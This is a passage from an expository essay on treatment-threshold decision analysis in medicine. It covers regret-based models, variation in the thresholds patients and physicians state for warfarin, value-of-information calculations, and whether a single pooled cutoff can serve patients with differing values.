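A third model starts from dual-processing theory in psychology, which holds that people think both intuitively and analytically. It begins with the ordinary threshold, t₀, and adjusts it for regret:

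t = t₀ × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (H₁/H₂) × (1 − B₁/H₁)]

H₂ is the harm of treatment according to the evidence, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of intuition. When γ is 0, the ordinary threshold t₀ applies. Suppose that t₀ is 10%, γ is 0.2, and H₁ equals H₂. A doctor who would regret a missed case three times as much as a needless treatment has a threshold of 7.5%, while one who would regret a missed case half as much as a needless treatment has a threshold of 10.6%. As γ approaches 1, the adjustment grows without limit and intuition determines the decision.

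Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested all three models on 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians. Each read three vignettes about a possible clot in the lung and three about the possible return of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The ratio of benefit to harm changed from one vignette to the next, while the probability of a clot stayed at 50%. Participants received the evidence on benefits and harms and the probability above which they should treat. They used sliders to show how much they would regret each kind of mistake and said whether they would treat.

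Their decisions changed with the balance of benefit and harm, as a threshold model predicts. For the possible clot, 98% would treat in the basic case and 39% when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm. For leukaemia, 66% would treat in the basic case, 20% when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm and 88% when it was larger. Across all six vignettes, the dual-processing model matched 85% of the decisions, the regret model 76% and the ordinary threshold model 68%.

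The comparison gives an advantage to the models that include regret, however, because they used each physician's own slider settings to predict that physician's decision, whereas the ordinary model used one threshold per vignette for everybody. The ordinary model recommended treatment in all six vignettes, so it was wrong about every physician who declined. It did best of the three models in the two cases with the most favourable ratio, where most physicians treated. The test is better evidence that physicians depart from the calculated threshold, even after reading it, than that any particular formula describes how they think.

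The physicians' regret also varied widely. In the clot vignette with the worse ratio, one physician regretted a missed case a twentieth as much as needless treatment, while another regretted a missed case almost nineteen times as much as needless treatment. These ratios give regret thresholds of 95% and 5% for the same imaginary patient and the same evidence.

Regret can raise or lower the treatment threshold, whereas an aversion to causing harm would only raise it. In Rwanda, including regret and costs raised the calculated threshold to 11.9%. But the South Asian physicians said they would regret a death from a missed case slightly more than a death from needless treatment (medians of 4 and 3, on a scale where a natural death counts as 1), and adding regret lowered their threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%. Greater regret over deaths caused by treatment therefore cannot explain why their direct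 scores gave a threshold of 25%.

A model of what doctors do also does not show whether they should do it. If a patient would feel terrible about a bleed caused by a drug, that feeling is part of what the patient stands to lose, so it is reasonable to count it. But if a doctor's regret set the threshold, a patient would get more or less treatment to spare someone else's feelings.

### Thresholds that patients state themselves

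Devereaux and colleagues measured patients' and doctors' thresholds in the same way. They interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients in Nova Scotia who were likely to develop it because they had had heart failure or a heart attack. None of the patients had ever taken the anticoagulant warfarin. Everyone read descriptions of strokes, severe bleeds and the inconvenience of treatment, then considered 100 patients who, without treatment, would have 12 strokes and 3 severe bleeds over two years.

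In one question, the interviewer fixed the harm of warfarin at two extra bleeds and asked how many strokes it would have to prevent. They started with all 12 strokes, then tried one, then 11, and so on until the answer changed. In another question, the interviewer fixed the benefit at eight fewer strokes and asked how many extra bleeds would be acceptable, up to a maximum of 22. The table gives the average answer, the standard deviation (how widely the answers spread around the average) and the range.

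| Per 100 people over two years | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes that warfarin must prevent | 1.8 (SD 1.9, range 1 to 11) | 2.5 (SD 1.6, range 1 to 6) |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 (SD 7.1, range 1 to 22) | 10.3 (SD 6.1, range 1 to 22) |

Patients were on average more afraid of strokes and less afraid of bleeds than physicians were. To prevent a single stroke, 74% of patients would take warfarin and 38% of physicians would recommend it. But the spread within each group is at least as important as the difference between the averages. Some people would accept one extra bleed and others 22 for the same benefit. Because 22 was the maximum in the interviews and 57% of patients reached it, the true spread must be wider than the standard deviation suggests.

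Because physicians' thresholds varied, a patient whose doctor would accept only three extra bleeds may never hear about a drug that the doctor in the next room would recommend. Physicians who saw more patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeding. The researchers found no link between patients' thresholds and their age, sex, income or education, so a guideline could not easily have sorted these patients into groups with similar values.

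Later measurements found a similar spread. In an iPad survey of 172 hospital patients with atrial fibrillation, 12% would not consider a drug to prevent clots even if it prevented every stroke. No risk of stroke is high enough for these patients to accept the drug, so they have no threshold. Among the rest, 42% were averse to the risk of bleeding and 15% were tolerant of it. The group would accept 4.4 major bleeds to prevent one stroke, but that figure does not describe the patients who refused the drug or those who were averse to or tolerant of bleeding risk.

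Such results also depend on who takes part. Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making*, surveyed Turkish patients who were already taking a drug to prevent clots. This sample leaves out anyone who has refused one, so it probably understates how much patients differ.

### How much of the spread is error

A guideline panel might accept these figures and still refuse to act on much of the spread in thresholds. Differences that arise because people misunderstand the facts or answer more or less at random are not differences in values, and nobody is obliged to act on them.

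Some of the evidence supports the panel. Devereaux and colleagues also asked about aspirin, which in their scenario prevented three strokes where warfarin prevented eight. Someone who accepts a fixed number of extra bleeds per stroke prevented should accept three-eighths as many with aspirin as with warfarin. The physicians' average would then fall from 10.3 to 3.9, but it fell only to 6.7. The patients' average fell only from 17.4 to 14.7, although the ceiling of 22 may hide part of the drop. This may be partly because warfarin is the more troublesome drug, but people's answers also seem to depend only weakly on the size of the benefit.

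Devereaux and colleagues cite a study that gave the same patients both a trade-off interview like their own and a decision analysis, which calculates the best choice from separate ratings of each outcome. The two methods often led to different recommendations. When the patients saw both results, more than twice as many said they would follow the interview as said they would follow the decision analysis. That is a reason to prefer the interview, but it doesn't show that the interview measures patients' values accurately.

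Past choices can also affect patients' answers. In another study they cite, patients who were not taking warfarin demanded a larger benefit from it than patients who were. Those who declined it after the interview did not see themselves as at risk of a stroke, even though the interview had just shown them the risk. Devereaux and colleagues think such patients were protecting a decision they had already made. To avoid this problem, they interviewed people who had not yet faced the choice. But these people had never had a stroke or a severe bleed, and Tom Fahey, in a commentary on Devereaux and colleagues, pointed out that patients who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life. Such an experience might change their thresholds.

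Other results count against treating the spread as error. Devereaux and colleagues tested everyone's understanding with two scenarios and excluded anyone who chose a drug that only caused bleeding or refused one that reduced both risks. If poor understanding caused the variation, we would expect the remaining patients' thresholds to be linked to education or to scores on a test of mental function. They found no such link, though 61 patients are too few to rule out a weak one. They didn't repeat their interviews, but they cite several studies in which people's thresholds were stable over time.

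Answers that look inconsistent may also reflect a real concern that the question left out. When the harm was fixed at two extra bleeds, physicians on average wanted 2.5 fewer strokes, as if a bleed were 1.25 times as bad as a stroke. When the benefit was fixed at eight fewer strokes, they accepted 10.3 extra bleeds, as if a bleed were 0.78 times as bad. The two answers are consistent if warfarin carries a fixed inconvenience about as bad as one stroke per 100 patients, and each bleed is about two-thirds as bad as a stroke. Nobody tested this explanation, but a panel that dismissed the answers as confused could be ignoring a reasonable dislike of the drug.

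The spread is also large enough that physicians would still differ greatly even if much of it were error. Suppose half the variance in their answers about bleeding was noise that would disappear if each physician answered many times. The standard deviation would fall from 6.1 to about 4.3 extra bleeds, around an average of 10.3, and one cutoff would still be wrong for many physicians.

Mistakes about facts can be corrected, so they need to be treated separately from differences in values. The South Asian physicians put the risk of dying from tuberculosis drugs at 0.7%, nearly eight times the published figure, but they underestimated the drugs' other serious side effects, at 1.5% against a published 5.8%. Using the published figures for all the risks raises their calculated threshold from 2.9% to 5.9%, still far below the 25% from their direct scores. Similarly, a patient who refuses warfarin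 because he does not believe he could have a stroke disagrees with his doctor about his risk, p, and better information might change his mind. If he accepts the figures and still refuses, he has a different threshold, t.

A panel's decision that interviews are too unreliable to use would not show that patients share a threshold. Each patient's threshold t would still lie somewhere in a wide range, and the doctor would know less about where.

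## Whether averaging over the uncertainty restores a single cutoff

A guideline panel could accept that risk estimates are uncertain and that thresholds differ, and still defend a single cutoff. The panel might argue that a doctor has to either treat or not treat, and that the rational way to choose is to average over whatever is uncertain. Treatment would then be the better choice whenever the patient's average risk is above the threshold calculated from the average benefit and the average harm, however wide the ranges are.

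### Why only the averages matter

The argument has four premises:

1. The doctor must choose now, and the only options are to treat or not to treat.
2. The better option is the one with the higher expected utility.
3. For any given benefit and harm, the gain from treating rises in a straight line with the probability of disease.
4. The probability is independent of the benefit and the harm, so learning one would tell the doctor nothing about the others.

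The conclusion follows in a few lines. When p, B and H are all uncertain, the expected gain from treating is the average of pB − (1 − p)H over all the values they might have. Writing E for an average,

E[gain] = E[pB] − E[(1 − p)H]

The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. With p̄, B̄ and H̄ for the three averages, this gives

E[gain] = p̄B̄ − (1 − p̄)H̄

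which is positive when p̄ is above H̄/(H̄ + B̄). That is the original threshold formula with averages in place of known values. The widths of the ranges have dropped out.

In the ovarian example, where B is 80 and H is 5, surgery brings a gain of 3.5 points for a woman whose risk is exactly 10%. If her risk is instead equally likely to be 2% or 18%, surgery brings either a loss of 3.3 points or a gain of 10.3, and the average is again a gain of 3.5. Given what is known, her chance of cancer is 10% in both cases, and the choice between surgery and no surgery depends only on that chance.

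The proof also holds when the treatment's effect is uncertain. The rivaroxaban trial did not establish whether the drug prevents 61% of clots or 91%, but a patient who has to decide today needs only the average of the plausible values.

### Deciding now and learning more

The health economist Karl Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that the rules of statistical inference are arbitrary and have no bearing on which treatment to adopt. In his view, a health service should choose the treatment with the highest average net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant, because waiting for significance gives up health or money in the meantime. The spread around the average matters only for the separate decision of whether to collect more evidence.

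Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, apply this reasoning to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial lasted 24 weeks, but a health service needs to know the drug's longer-term effects. The best evidence on how long the effect lasts was a survey of 13 clinical experts. The analysis represents their answers with a mean of 78 weeks and a standard deviation of 47 weeks. Despite this uncertainty, the health service still has to decide whether to pay for the drug, and refusing it also has consequences for patients.

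Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, extend the argument to prediction models. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station. On past journeys, the downtown bus got there in time on 70% of trips and the crosstown bus on 67%, a difference far from statistical significance. The statistician should still take the downtown bus, even if the difference were only half a percentage point, because the crosstown bus is slightly less likely to get there in time. After the trip, it would make sense to collect more journey times to inform the next choice.

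They also show the consequences of requiring statistical significance before using a model. In their hypothetical study, researchers test a model for aggressive prostate cancer on 600 men, all of whom would otherwise have a biopsy. At a 10% cutoff, the model spares nine biopsies per 100 men, after allowing for the cancers it misses. This result falls just short of significance (p = 0.058), and a study with a reasonable chance of reaching it would need four or five times as many men. At a 7.5% cutoff, it would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would be too few. While researchers recruited the extra men, doctors would keep doing biopsies that are unnecessary according to the best available evidence.

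Vickers and colleagues would recommend the model even if the confidence interval included substantial harm, because patients will need treatment decisions before another study is done. In that case they would also ask for more data. But they are wary of doing so automatically, because money spent on one study can't be spent on another and because opponents of tobacco and pollution controls have used calls for research to delay them.

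### Finding the right average

The proof requires the average of p, which may differ from the risk that a prediction model displays. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, which favours biopsy, but the average of his bootstrap risks is 4.7%, so he should not have one. By their calculation, the expected utility of biopsy is 0.11 points lower than that of no biopsy. The median of the bootstrap risks is 4.3%, but the proof does not use the median. A man with the same risks and a threshold of 4.5% should have the biopsy because the average is above his threshold, even though more than half of the bootstrap risks are below it.

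In this example the average may not be more accurate than the equation's figure, although Riley and colleagues consider it to be. A logistic regression adds up a score from the predictors and converts it into a probability along an S-shaped curve. At low risks the curve bends upwards, so an error that raises the score changes the probability more than an equal error that lowers it. If the score behind the 5.1% might be half a unit too high or too low, the risk is 3.2% or 8.1%, which averages 5.6%. The curve's shape would therefore push the average above 5.1%. The bootstrap average was lower because most of the bootstrap models gave this man a lower risk than the original model did. One possible cause is that models refitted to resampled data tend to make low risks too low and high risks too high. If so, 5.1% may be nearer the truth. The difference matters little for this man, since both figures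 are close to his threshold and the loss from a wrong choice is small.

An average over bootstrap risks also leaves out model uncertainty and applicability uncertainty. To include them, someone has to decide how much weight to give each rival model. An equal-weighted average of the 19 techniques that Li and colleagues applied to heart disease would have been too low, because several underestimated the risks. Some decision theorists reject averaging when nobody can defend the weights.

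The risk and the benefit of treatment may also be correlated. Suppose a woman may carry a gene that makes ovarian cancer both more likely and faster-growing, so that early surgery saves more. Without the gene, her risk is 2% and the benefit of surgery is 40 points. With it, her risk is 8% and the benefit is 120. The two possibilities are equally likely, and a needless operation does 5 points of harm. Her average risk is 5% and the average benefit is 80. These averages put her risk below the 5.9% threshold and give surgery an expected loss of 0.75 points. But surgery has an expected loss of 4.1 points if she lacks the gene and an expected gain of 5.0 if she has it, so its overall expected gain is 0.45 points and it is the better choice.

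The general formula has an extra term for the tendency of p to be high when B and H are high, which statisticians call covariance:

E[gain] = p̄B̄ − (1 − p̄)H̄ + Cov(p, B + H)

When risk and benefit rise together, the width of their ranges can change today's decision. If the woman's risk were 3.5% or 6.5% and the benefit 60 or 100, the averages would all stay the same, but the extra term would shrink from 1.2 to 0.3 and surgery would be the worse choice.

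### Two patients and three pooled cutoffs

The discussion so far concerns uncertainty about one patient. A panel that sets one cutoff for everyone averages over patients who actually differ, and the proof does not support that.

Ruth and Paul each have a 20% risk of a disease. Ruth thinks needless treatment is a tenth as bad as missing treatment she needs, so her threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Paul thinks the two are equally bad, so his threshold is 50%. Their risk is above her threshold but below his, so only Ruth should have the treatment.

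A panel that wants one cutoff for both Ruth and Paul has to average their benefits and harms, which requires a common unit. Ruth's threshold determines only the ratio of her harm to her benefit, so a benefit of 1 and a harm of 0.1 lead to the same choices as a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1. The panel therefore has to decide how to compare Ruth's benefits and harms with Paul's, and the cutoff depends on that decision.

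| What the panel treats as equal for both | Ruth's B and H | Paul's B and H | Average B and H | Pooled cutoff | Advice to both at 20% risk | Wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.55 | 35% | Do not treat | Ruth |
| The harm | 10 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 5.5 and 1 | 15% | Treat | Paul |
| The sum of benefit and harm | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 30% | Do not treat | Ruth |

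Averaging the two thresholds also gives 30%, because it is the same calculation as the last row. That row uses the scale Dominitz and Manski chose for convenience, on which each person's harm equals their threshold, so the average is not a neutral compromise.

If the benefit is the same for both, Paul must mind needless treatment ten times as much as Ruth does. If the harm is the same, Ruth must gain ten times as much from treatment as Paul does. Both claims compare one person's gains or losses with another's, and the patients' answers about their own trade-offs can't show which is true. Health economists usually settle this by convention, using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and death as 0 for everyone. A health service that has to divide a budget needs some such rule. But if Ruth and Paul each use their own threshold, no such comparison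 is needed, because each gets the better option for them however their gains and losses are scaled against each other.

The same problem can arise with a single patient. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger without knowing whether the stranger's values are like Ruth's or Paul's must also pick a scale before averaging. Most patients are awake, so the doctor can ask them about their values.

Claxton and colleagues do not average over values either. They treat the amount society will pay for an extra QALY as fixed and repeat the analysis for amounts between $1,000 and $100,000, reasoning that the analyst may not know the figure but the decision maker will know it when choosing. They also leave price differences between places out of their probability distributions, because these are variability rather than uncertainty. By the same reasoning, a panel should not average over patients' ratios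 of harm to benefit, since the patient is the one who knows the ratio, or can at least try to state it.

### Average preferences in prostate cancer

Sommers, Beard and colleagues (2007), in *Decision Analysis Using Individual Patient Preferences to Determine Optimal Treatment*, measured how often relying on an average is misleading. They surveyed Boston-area men with untreated localised prostate cancer, and 156 gave usable answers. Each man imagined having ten years to live with a given condition and said how much of that time he would give up to be free of it. For bowel problems, at least a tenth of the men would have given up five years or more, while at least a tenth would have given up nothing. Twenty-six men would not have given up any time to avoid any of the conditions, including cancer that had spread.

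The researchers put these answers into a model of four options: surgery, external radiation, radioactive implants and watchful waiting. For 30% of the men, the best treatment differed from the best one for a man with the same age and tumour but average preferences. Those men would each have lost 0.13 QALYs, or about a month and a half of perfect health, if they had been treated according to average preferences.

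For younger men with aggressive tumours, surgery and external radiation beat the other two options whatever their preferences. A 60-year-old with a high-risk tumour and average preferences could expect 9.6 or 9.9 QALYs from them, against 7.5 from implants or waiting. Preferences mattered more for low-risk tumours and older men, where the options were closer together. For an 80-year-old with a low-risk tumour, all four were worth between 6.2 and 6.5 QALYs. The 30% therefore probably includes some near-ties, in which a man loses little by getting his second-best treatment. The sample was also unusual, since about three-quarters of the men had finished college and fewer than half of those invited replied.

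Costs raise the same issue. Ioannidis and Garber (2011), in *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, point out that a treatment with one published ratio of cost to health gain may be good value for one person and poor value for another. People differ in their priorities, their attitudes to risk, and the range of outcomes they face.

### What it is worth to know the risk

Even for a single patient, the argument for averages assumes that the doctor must choose now between two options. Often the doctor can find out more first, and whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the width of the range.

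Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, the expected gain from resolving an uncertainty before deciding. As Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain, the gain comes from a lower chance of making the wrong decision. If the doctor could remove the uncertainty entirely, the gain would be the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. For a choice between treating and not treating, where not treating counts as zero, it is

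EVPI = E[the larger of gain and 0] − the larger of E[gain] and 0

The first term is the average result if the doctor learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the result of choosing now.

The woman in the earlier example has a risk of ovarian cancer of either 2% or 18%. Surgery now has an expected gain of 3.5 points. If her doctor could first learn which risk is hers, she would have surgery only if it was 18%. She would then have a 50% chance of gaining 10.3 points and would otherwise gain nothing, an average of 5.15. The information is worth the difference between the two averages, 1.65 points. The table compares this with other ranges.

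| Possible risks, equally likely | Average risk | Gain from surgery now | Gain from learning the risk first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% or 12% | 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2% or 18% | 10% | 3.5 | 5.15 | 1.65 |
| 0% or 20% | 10% | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 30% or 90% | 60% | 46 | 46 | 0 |

In the last row the risk is extremely uncertain, but the information is worthless because surgery is the right choice at both ends of the range. Information has value only when it could change the decision. Riley and colleagues similarly suggest that if 60% of a patient's bootstrap risk estimates fall on one side of the threshold and 40% on the other, the doctor might look for further information before acting.

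The 1.65 points are also the most harm she should accept to get the information. Suppose a second opinion on the scan would settle which risk is hers. She should wait for it if the delay would do less than 1.65 points of harm, and have surgery now if it would do more. A perfect test for the cancer itself would be worth 4.5 points, because only the one woman in ten who needs surgery would then have it, for an average gain of 8 points.

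A health service can apply the same calculation to a whole population. Claxton and colleagues treat the EVPI as the most that further research could be worth, and Jackson and colleagues multiply the value for one person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in the future. A real study reduces uncertainty but does not eliminate it, so it is worth less than the EVPI. Its value is called the expected value of sample information and depends on the study's size.

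Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, calculated the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built the model on 1,000 patients and assumed that doctors would treat more aggressively above a 2% risk. They measured net benefit, which is the number of true positives per patient minus 1/49 of the number of false positives per patient, because the odds at a 2% threshold are 1 to 49. Treating everyone scored 0.0478, the model 0.0484 and a model with the correct risks an expected 0.0489. The EVPI was therefore 0.0005, equivalent to five extra true positives per 10,000 patients. The model itself improved on treating everyone by only 0.0006, so the correct risks would have nearly doubled that gain. When they used all 40,830 patients in the dataset, the EVPI fell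 below 0.00001.

*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* reports a similar calculation for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. The highest EVPI at any threshold of interest was about 0.003, so removing the remaining uncertainty would be expected to gain at most about three net true positives per 1,000 decisions. Both results are reassuring about estimation uncertainty but provide little information about other sources of uncertainty. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that their figure does not account for predictors missing from the model or differences between the original patients and later ones. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to studies that test an existing model in new patients.

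Sadatsafavi and colleagues also state that the decision to adopt a model is separate from the decision to study it further only when the decision maker is neutral about risk and adoption has no irrecoverable costs. Either condition may fail. A hospital that builds a model into its electronic records and then abandons it does not get the money back. A health service may also not be neutral about risk. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 women a 10% chance of ovarian cancer and that the true figure is either 2% for all of them or 18% for all of them. Operating on all of them would cause a net 33 deaths or severe illnesses in the first case and prevent a net 103 in the second. On average, operating still prevents 35, but a health service might reasonably hesitate when the result for all the women depends on the same unknown. If each woman's risk were independently 2% or 18%, the total prevented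 would almost certainly be close to 35.

Adopting a treatment can also make research harder, since few patients will join a trial in which they might not get a treatment already available to everyone. Claxton returned to the subject in *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012), a report on when NICE, which advises the health service in England, should recommend a treatment only as part of a research programme. Under such a recommendation, uncertainty does affect who gets the treatment today.

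### What it is worth to know the patient

The same formula measures how much is lost by using one cutoff for people who differ, when averaging over the patients in a population instead of over one patient's possible risks. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, call this loss the expected value of individualised care. It is the average result when each patient gets what is best for them, minus the average result when everyone gets whatever is best for the group.

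For Ruth and Paul at a 20% risk, on the scale that gives them equal benefits, treatment is worth 0.12 to Ruth and −0.6 to Paul. The best single policy is to treat neither, which yields zero, while treating only Ruth yields 0.12, or 0.06 per patient. Among 100 patients, half like Ruth and half like Paul, the gain from individual decisions would equal the benefit of successfully treating six more people with the disease. On the scale that gives them equal harms, the best single policy is to treat both, and individual decisions gain 0.3 per patient in units of that harm. At a risk of 5% or 60%, the gain is zero on either scale because Ruth and Paul should make the same choice. The gain is highest at the pooled cutoff, where the panel's advice changes.

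Basu and Meltzer applied the idea to treatment choices for 65-year-olds with prostate cancer in the United States. Finding the treatment that was cost-effective on average was worth about $0.7 million a year, compared with about $70 million for finding the cost-effective treatment for each man given his own preferences. Results from Sommers and colleagues suggest the size of the gain per man. If 30% of men would lose 0.13 QALYs, the average loss is about 0.04 QALYs, or two weeks of perfect health. At $50,000 per QALY, Claxton and colleagues' central value, that is nearly $2,000 per man before any difference in treatment costs, enough to cover the cost of a long conversation about his preferences.

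Insurance can eliminate the gain. Basu and Meltzer found that almost none of the $70 million gain remained when treatment costs played no part in the choice. A man who pays the same for every treatment has reason to choose the one he likes best, even if it costs far more than one he likes almost as much, and the extra cost can cancel his benefit.

Doctors also can't act on every difference between patients. Rothery, Alarid Escudero and colleagues (2025), in *PD144 Uncertainty In Precision Medicine*, separate differences that known characteristics explain from systematic differences that nobody can yet explain and from random variation. A doctor can ask about preferences before deciding, but the answers contain errors. Suppose the interview misclassifies a share e of patients like Ruth as being like Paul, and the same share of patients like Paul as being like Ruth. At a 20% risk, on the equal-benefit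 scale, acting on the answers yields 0.06 − 0.36e per patient, while treating nobody yields 0. Asking is therefore better than the single policy only if fewer than one answer in six is wrong. On the equal-harm scale, the limit is one in three.

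## Deciding when both the probability and the threshold are ranges

Averaging over the possible values of a patient's risk requires knowing how likely each value is, and often nobody knows. Suppose a study enrols 1,000 people with the same findings and 100 of them never come back. Of the 900 who do, 90 (10%) have the disease. If none of the missing people has it, the rate among all 1,000 is 9%, and if all of them do, it is 19%. A study ten times as large with the same proportions would give the same range.

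Analysts often assume that the missing people resemble the others, and report 10%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers that assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised trial, and would start from the full range of 9 to 19%. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range but make the result less credible. The data provide no weights for the values in the range, so there is no average to compare with a threshold. Manski adds that a decision maker can act without first choosing one of several theories that fit the evidence.

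### Robust and contested cases

Suppose reasonable people's thresholds for a treatment run from 5% to 20%. The table compares three patients whose risks are also known only as ranges.

| Patient's risk | Best choice at a 5% threshold | Best choice at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30% | Treat | Treat |
| 1–4% | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 8–15% | Treat | Do not treat |

The gain from treating is (B + H)(p − t), which is positive whenever p is above t. Treating is therefore best for every combination of values if the lowest plausible risk is above the highest reasonable threshold. Withholding treatment is best for every combination if the highest plausible risk is below the lowest reasonable threshold. In both cases the decision is robust because it doesn't depend on the exact risk or threshold. If the ranges overlap, the best choice depends on which values are used, so the decision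 is contested.

Requiring that the risk and threshold ranges not overlap assumes that any risk in one range can occur with any threshold in the other, which makes the test too strict when the two rise together. Frailty, for example, may raise both a patient's risk of a disease and the harm she would suffer from treatment. Suppose her risk is either 6% with a threshold of 4%, or 12% with a threshold of 10%. Treatment is best in both cases, even though the ranges overlap.

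For the patient whose risk is 8–15%, better information about that risk would not be enough to decide on treatment. Wherever her risk lies in that range, she should have the treatment if her threshold is 5% but not if it is 20%. Asking about her values could settle the decision, because the uncertainty about her risk matters only if her threshold is between 8% and 15%.

A panel cannot remove contested cases by moving its cutoff. Suppose four groups of 100 patients have risks of exactly 8%, 11%, 14% and 17%, and thresholds in each group are spread evenly between 5% and 20%. In the 11% group, the 40 patients with a threshold below 11% should be treated and the other 60 should not. The table shows how many patients get the wrong decision for their own values.

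| Cutoff | Risk 8% | Risk 11% | Risk 14% | Risk 17% | Total misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| 12.5% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| 16% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| 19% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 200 |

Raising the cutoff from 10% to 12.5% spares 60 people in the 11% group a treatment they should not have, but takes it away from 40 who should have it. Some cutoffs misjudge fewer people than others, but all misjudge at least 120 of the 400. If treatment were based on each patient's own threshold, none of them would get the wrong treatment. Patients with robust decisions, on which all reasonable views agree, are unaffected as long as the cutoff stays between 5% and 20%, but a cutoff of 3% or 25% would misjudge some of them too.

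### Putting the patient's values on the second axis

The usual threshold method holds the patient's values fixed and solves for a threshold probability of disease. Nease and Bonduelle's *Solid Recommendations from Soft Numbers* (1987) instead holds the probability fixed and solves for the patient's values. Its basic case has one disease and three outcomes: the patient is cured, still has the disease, or is dead.

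A simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose that a treatment kills a share m of the people who take it and cures everyone else who is ill. The patient rates life with the disease at u, on a scale where death is 0 and being cured is 1. With treatment, the expected utility is 1 − m. Without it, the expected utility is p·u + (1 − p). The two are equal at

u* = 1 − m/p

If the treatment kills 1% of patients and the probability of disease is 20%, the utility threshold u* is 0.95. Someone who rates life with the disease at either 0.7 or 0.8 should have the treatment, so the doctor does not need a precise rating. The probability can also be imprecise. As it rises from 10% to 40%, u* rises from 0.90 to 0.975, and a rating of 0.7 is still far below it. Nease and Bonduelle also derive two utility thresholds for deciding whether to order a test.

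Edgell and colleagues let the probability and the patient's values vary together. Their example is carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist, because patients differ widely both in how likely they are to have it and in how much the symptoms trouble them. They plot the probability of disease, P, on one axis. The other axis shows U, the gain in utility if the patient returned to perfect health. With C for the burden of treatment and E for the average health of people with the disease after treatment, a patient does equally well with or without treatment when

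U = C/P + (1 − E)

Treatment is better above this curve. Suppose C is 0.05 and E is 0.95. At a 50% probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile if the patient would gain more than 0.15 from perfect health. At 10%, the gain has to be more than 0.55. Below about 5.3%, no symptoms are bad enough to justify treatment. If the patient would gain less than 0.10, treatment is not worthwhile even when the diagnosis is certain.

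When the probability and the gain are ranges, a patient is represented by a rectangle in this model rather than a point. Because the curve slopes downwards, it is enough to check the corner where both values are lowest and the corner where both are highest. For a patient whose probability is 30–60% and whose gain is 0.3–0.5, the worst corner for treatment is 30% and 0.3. The curve there is at 0.22, below the patient's gain, so treatment is best throughout the rectangle. If the probability were 10–30%, the same gain would be too small at the lowest corner and large enough at the highest, and the case would be contested.

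Edgell and colleagues accept that the probability or the threshold alone is enough when patients barely differ on the other. For example, after tests have confirmed prostate cancer, the probability is close to 1 and the decision depends on the man's values. Before a biopsy, both matter. Riley and colleagues describe two men, aged 85 and 40, who share an estimated risk of 0.5% with a range of 0.1% to 10%. They give neither man a threshold, but if the older man, who has several other illnesses, would want a biopsy only above 15%, forgoing it is a robust decision because his whole range lies below 15%. If the younger man would want one only above 3%, his decision is contested because his range includes risks on both sides of 3%. A universal cutoff of 3% applied to the point estimate would advise both men against a biopsy and hide this difference.

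### Rules for contested cases

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational person may hold a set of probabilities and a set of values without singling out one of either as correct. On his view, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility for at least one combination of a probability and a value from those sets. For the patient at 8–15%, both treating and not treating are permissible, and Levi allowed other considerations to decide between them.

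Manski (2018), in *Personalized Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, takes a similar first step by discarding any option that does worse than another in every possible case. He regards all the remaining options as reasonable. This may discard very little. In the setting of *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), where even unlimited data would narrow the treatment effect only to a range, every rule for turning data into a treatment decision, "no matter how exotic", passes this kind of test.

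Other rules, such as maximin, pick one option. The statistician Abraham Wald made maximin a standard rule in decision theory, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an influential modern form in 1989. The decision maker finds the lowest expected utility of each option across all the probabilities considered possible, then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. When the doubt is about the diagnosis, the worst case is the highest probability of illness whether or not the patient has treatment. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* points out that the decision maker then acts on that highest probability and strongly favours treating. A woman whose risk of ovarian cancer is between 2% and 18% would decide as if it were 18%.

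When the doubt is about the treatment, maximin has the opposite effect. If a new treatment might do more harm than good, its worst case is always below the known results of existing care. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that maximin then preserves the status quo whatever the data. Critics have noted this weakness since the statistician Leonard Savage wrote about it in 1951.

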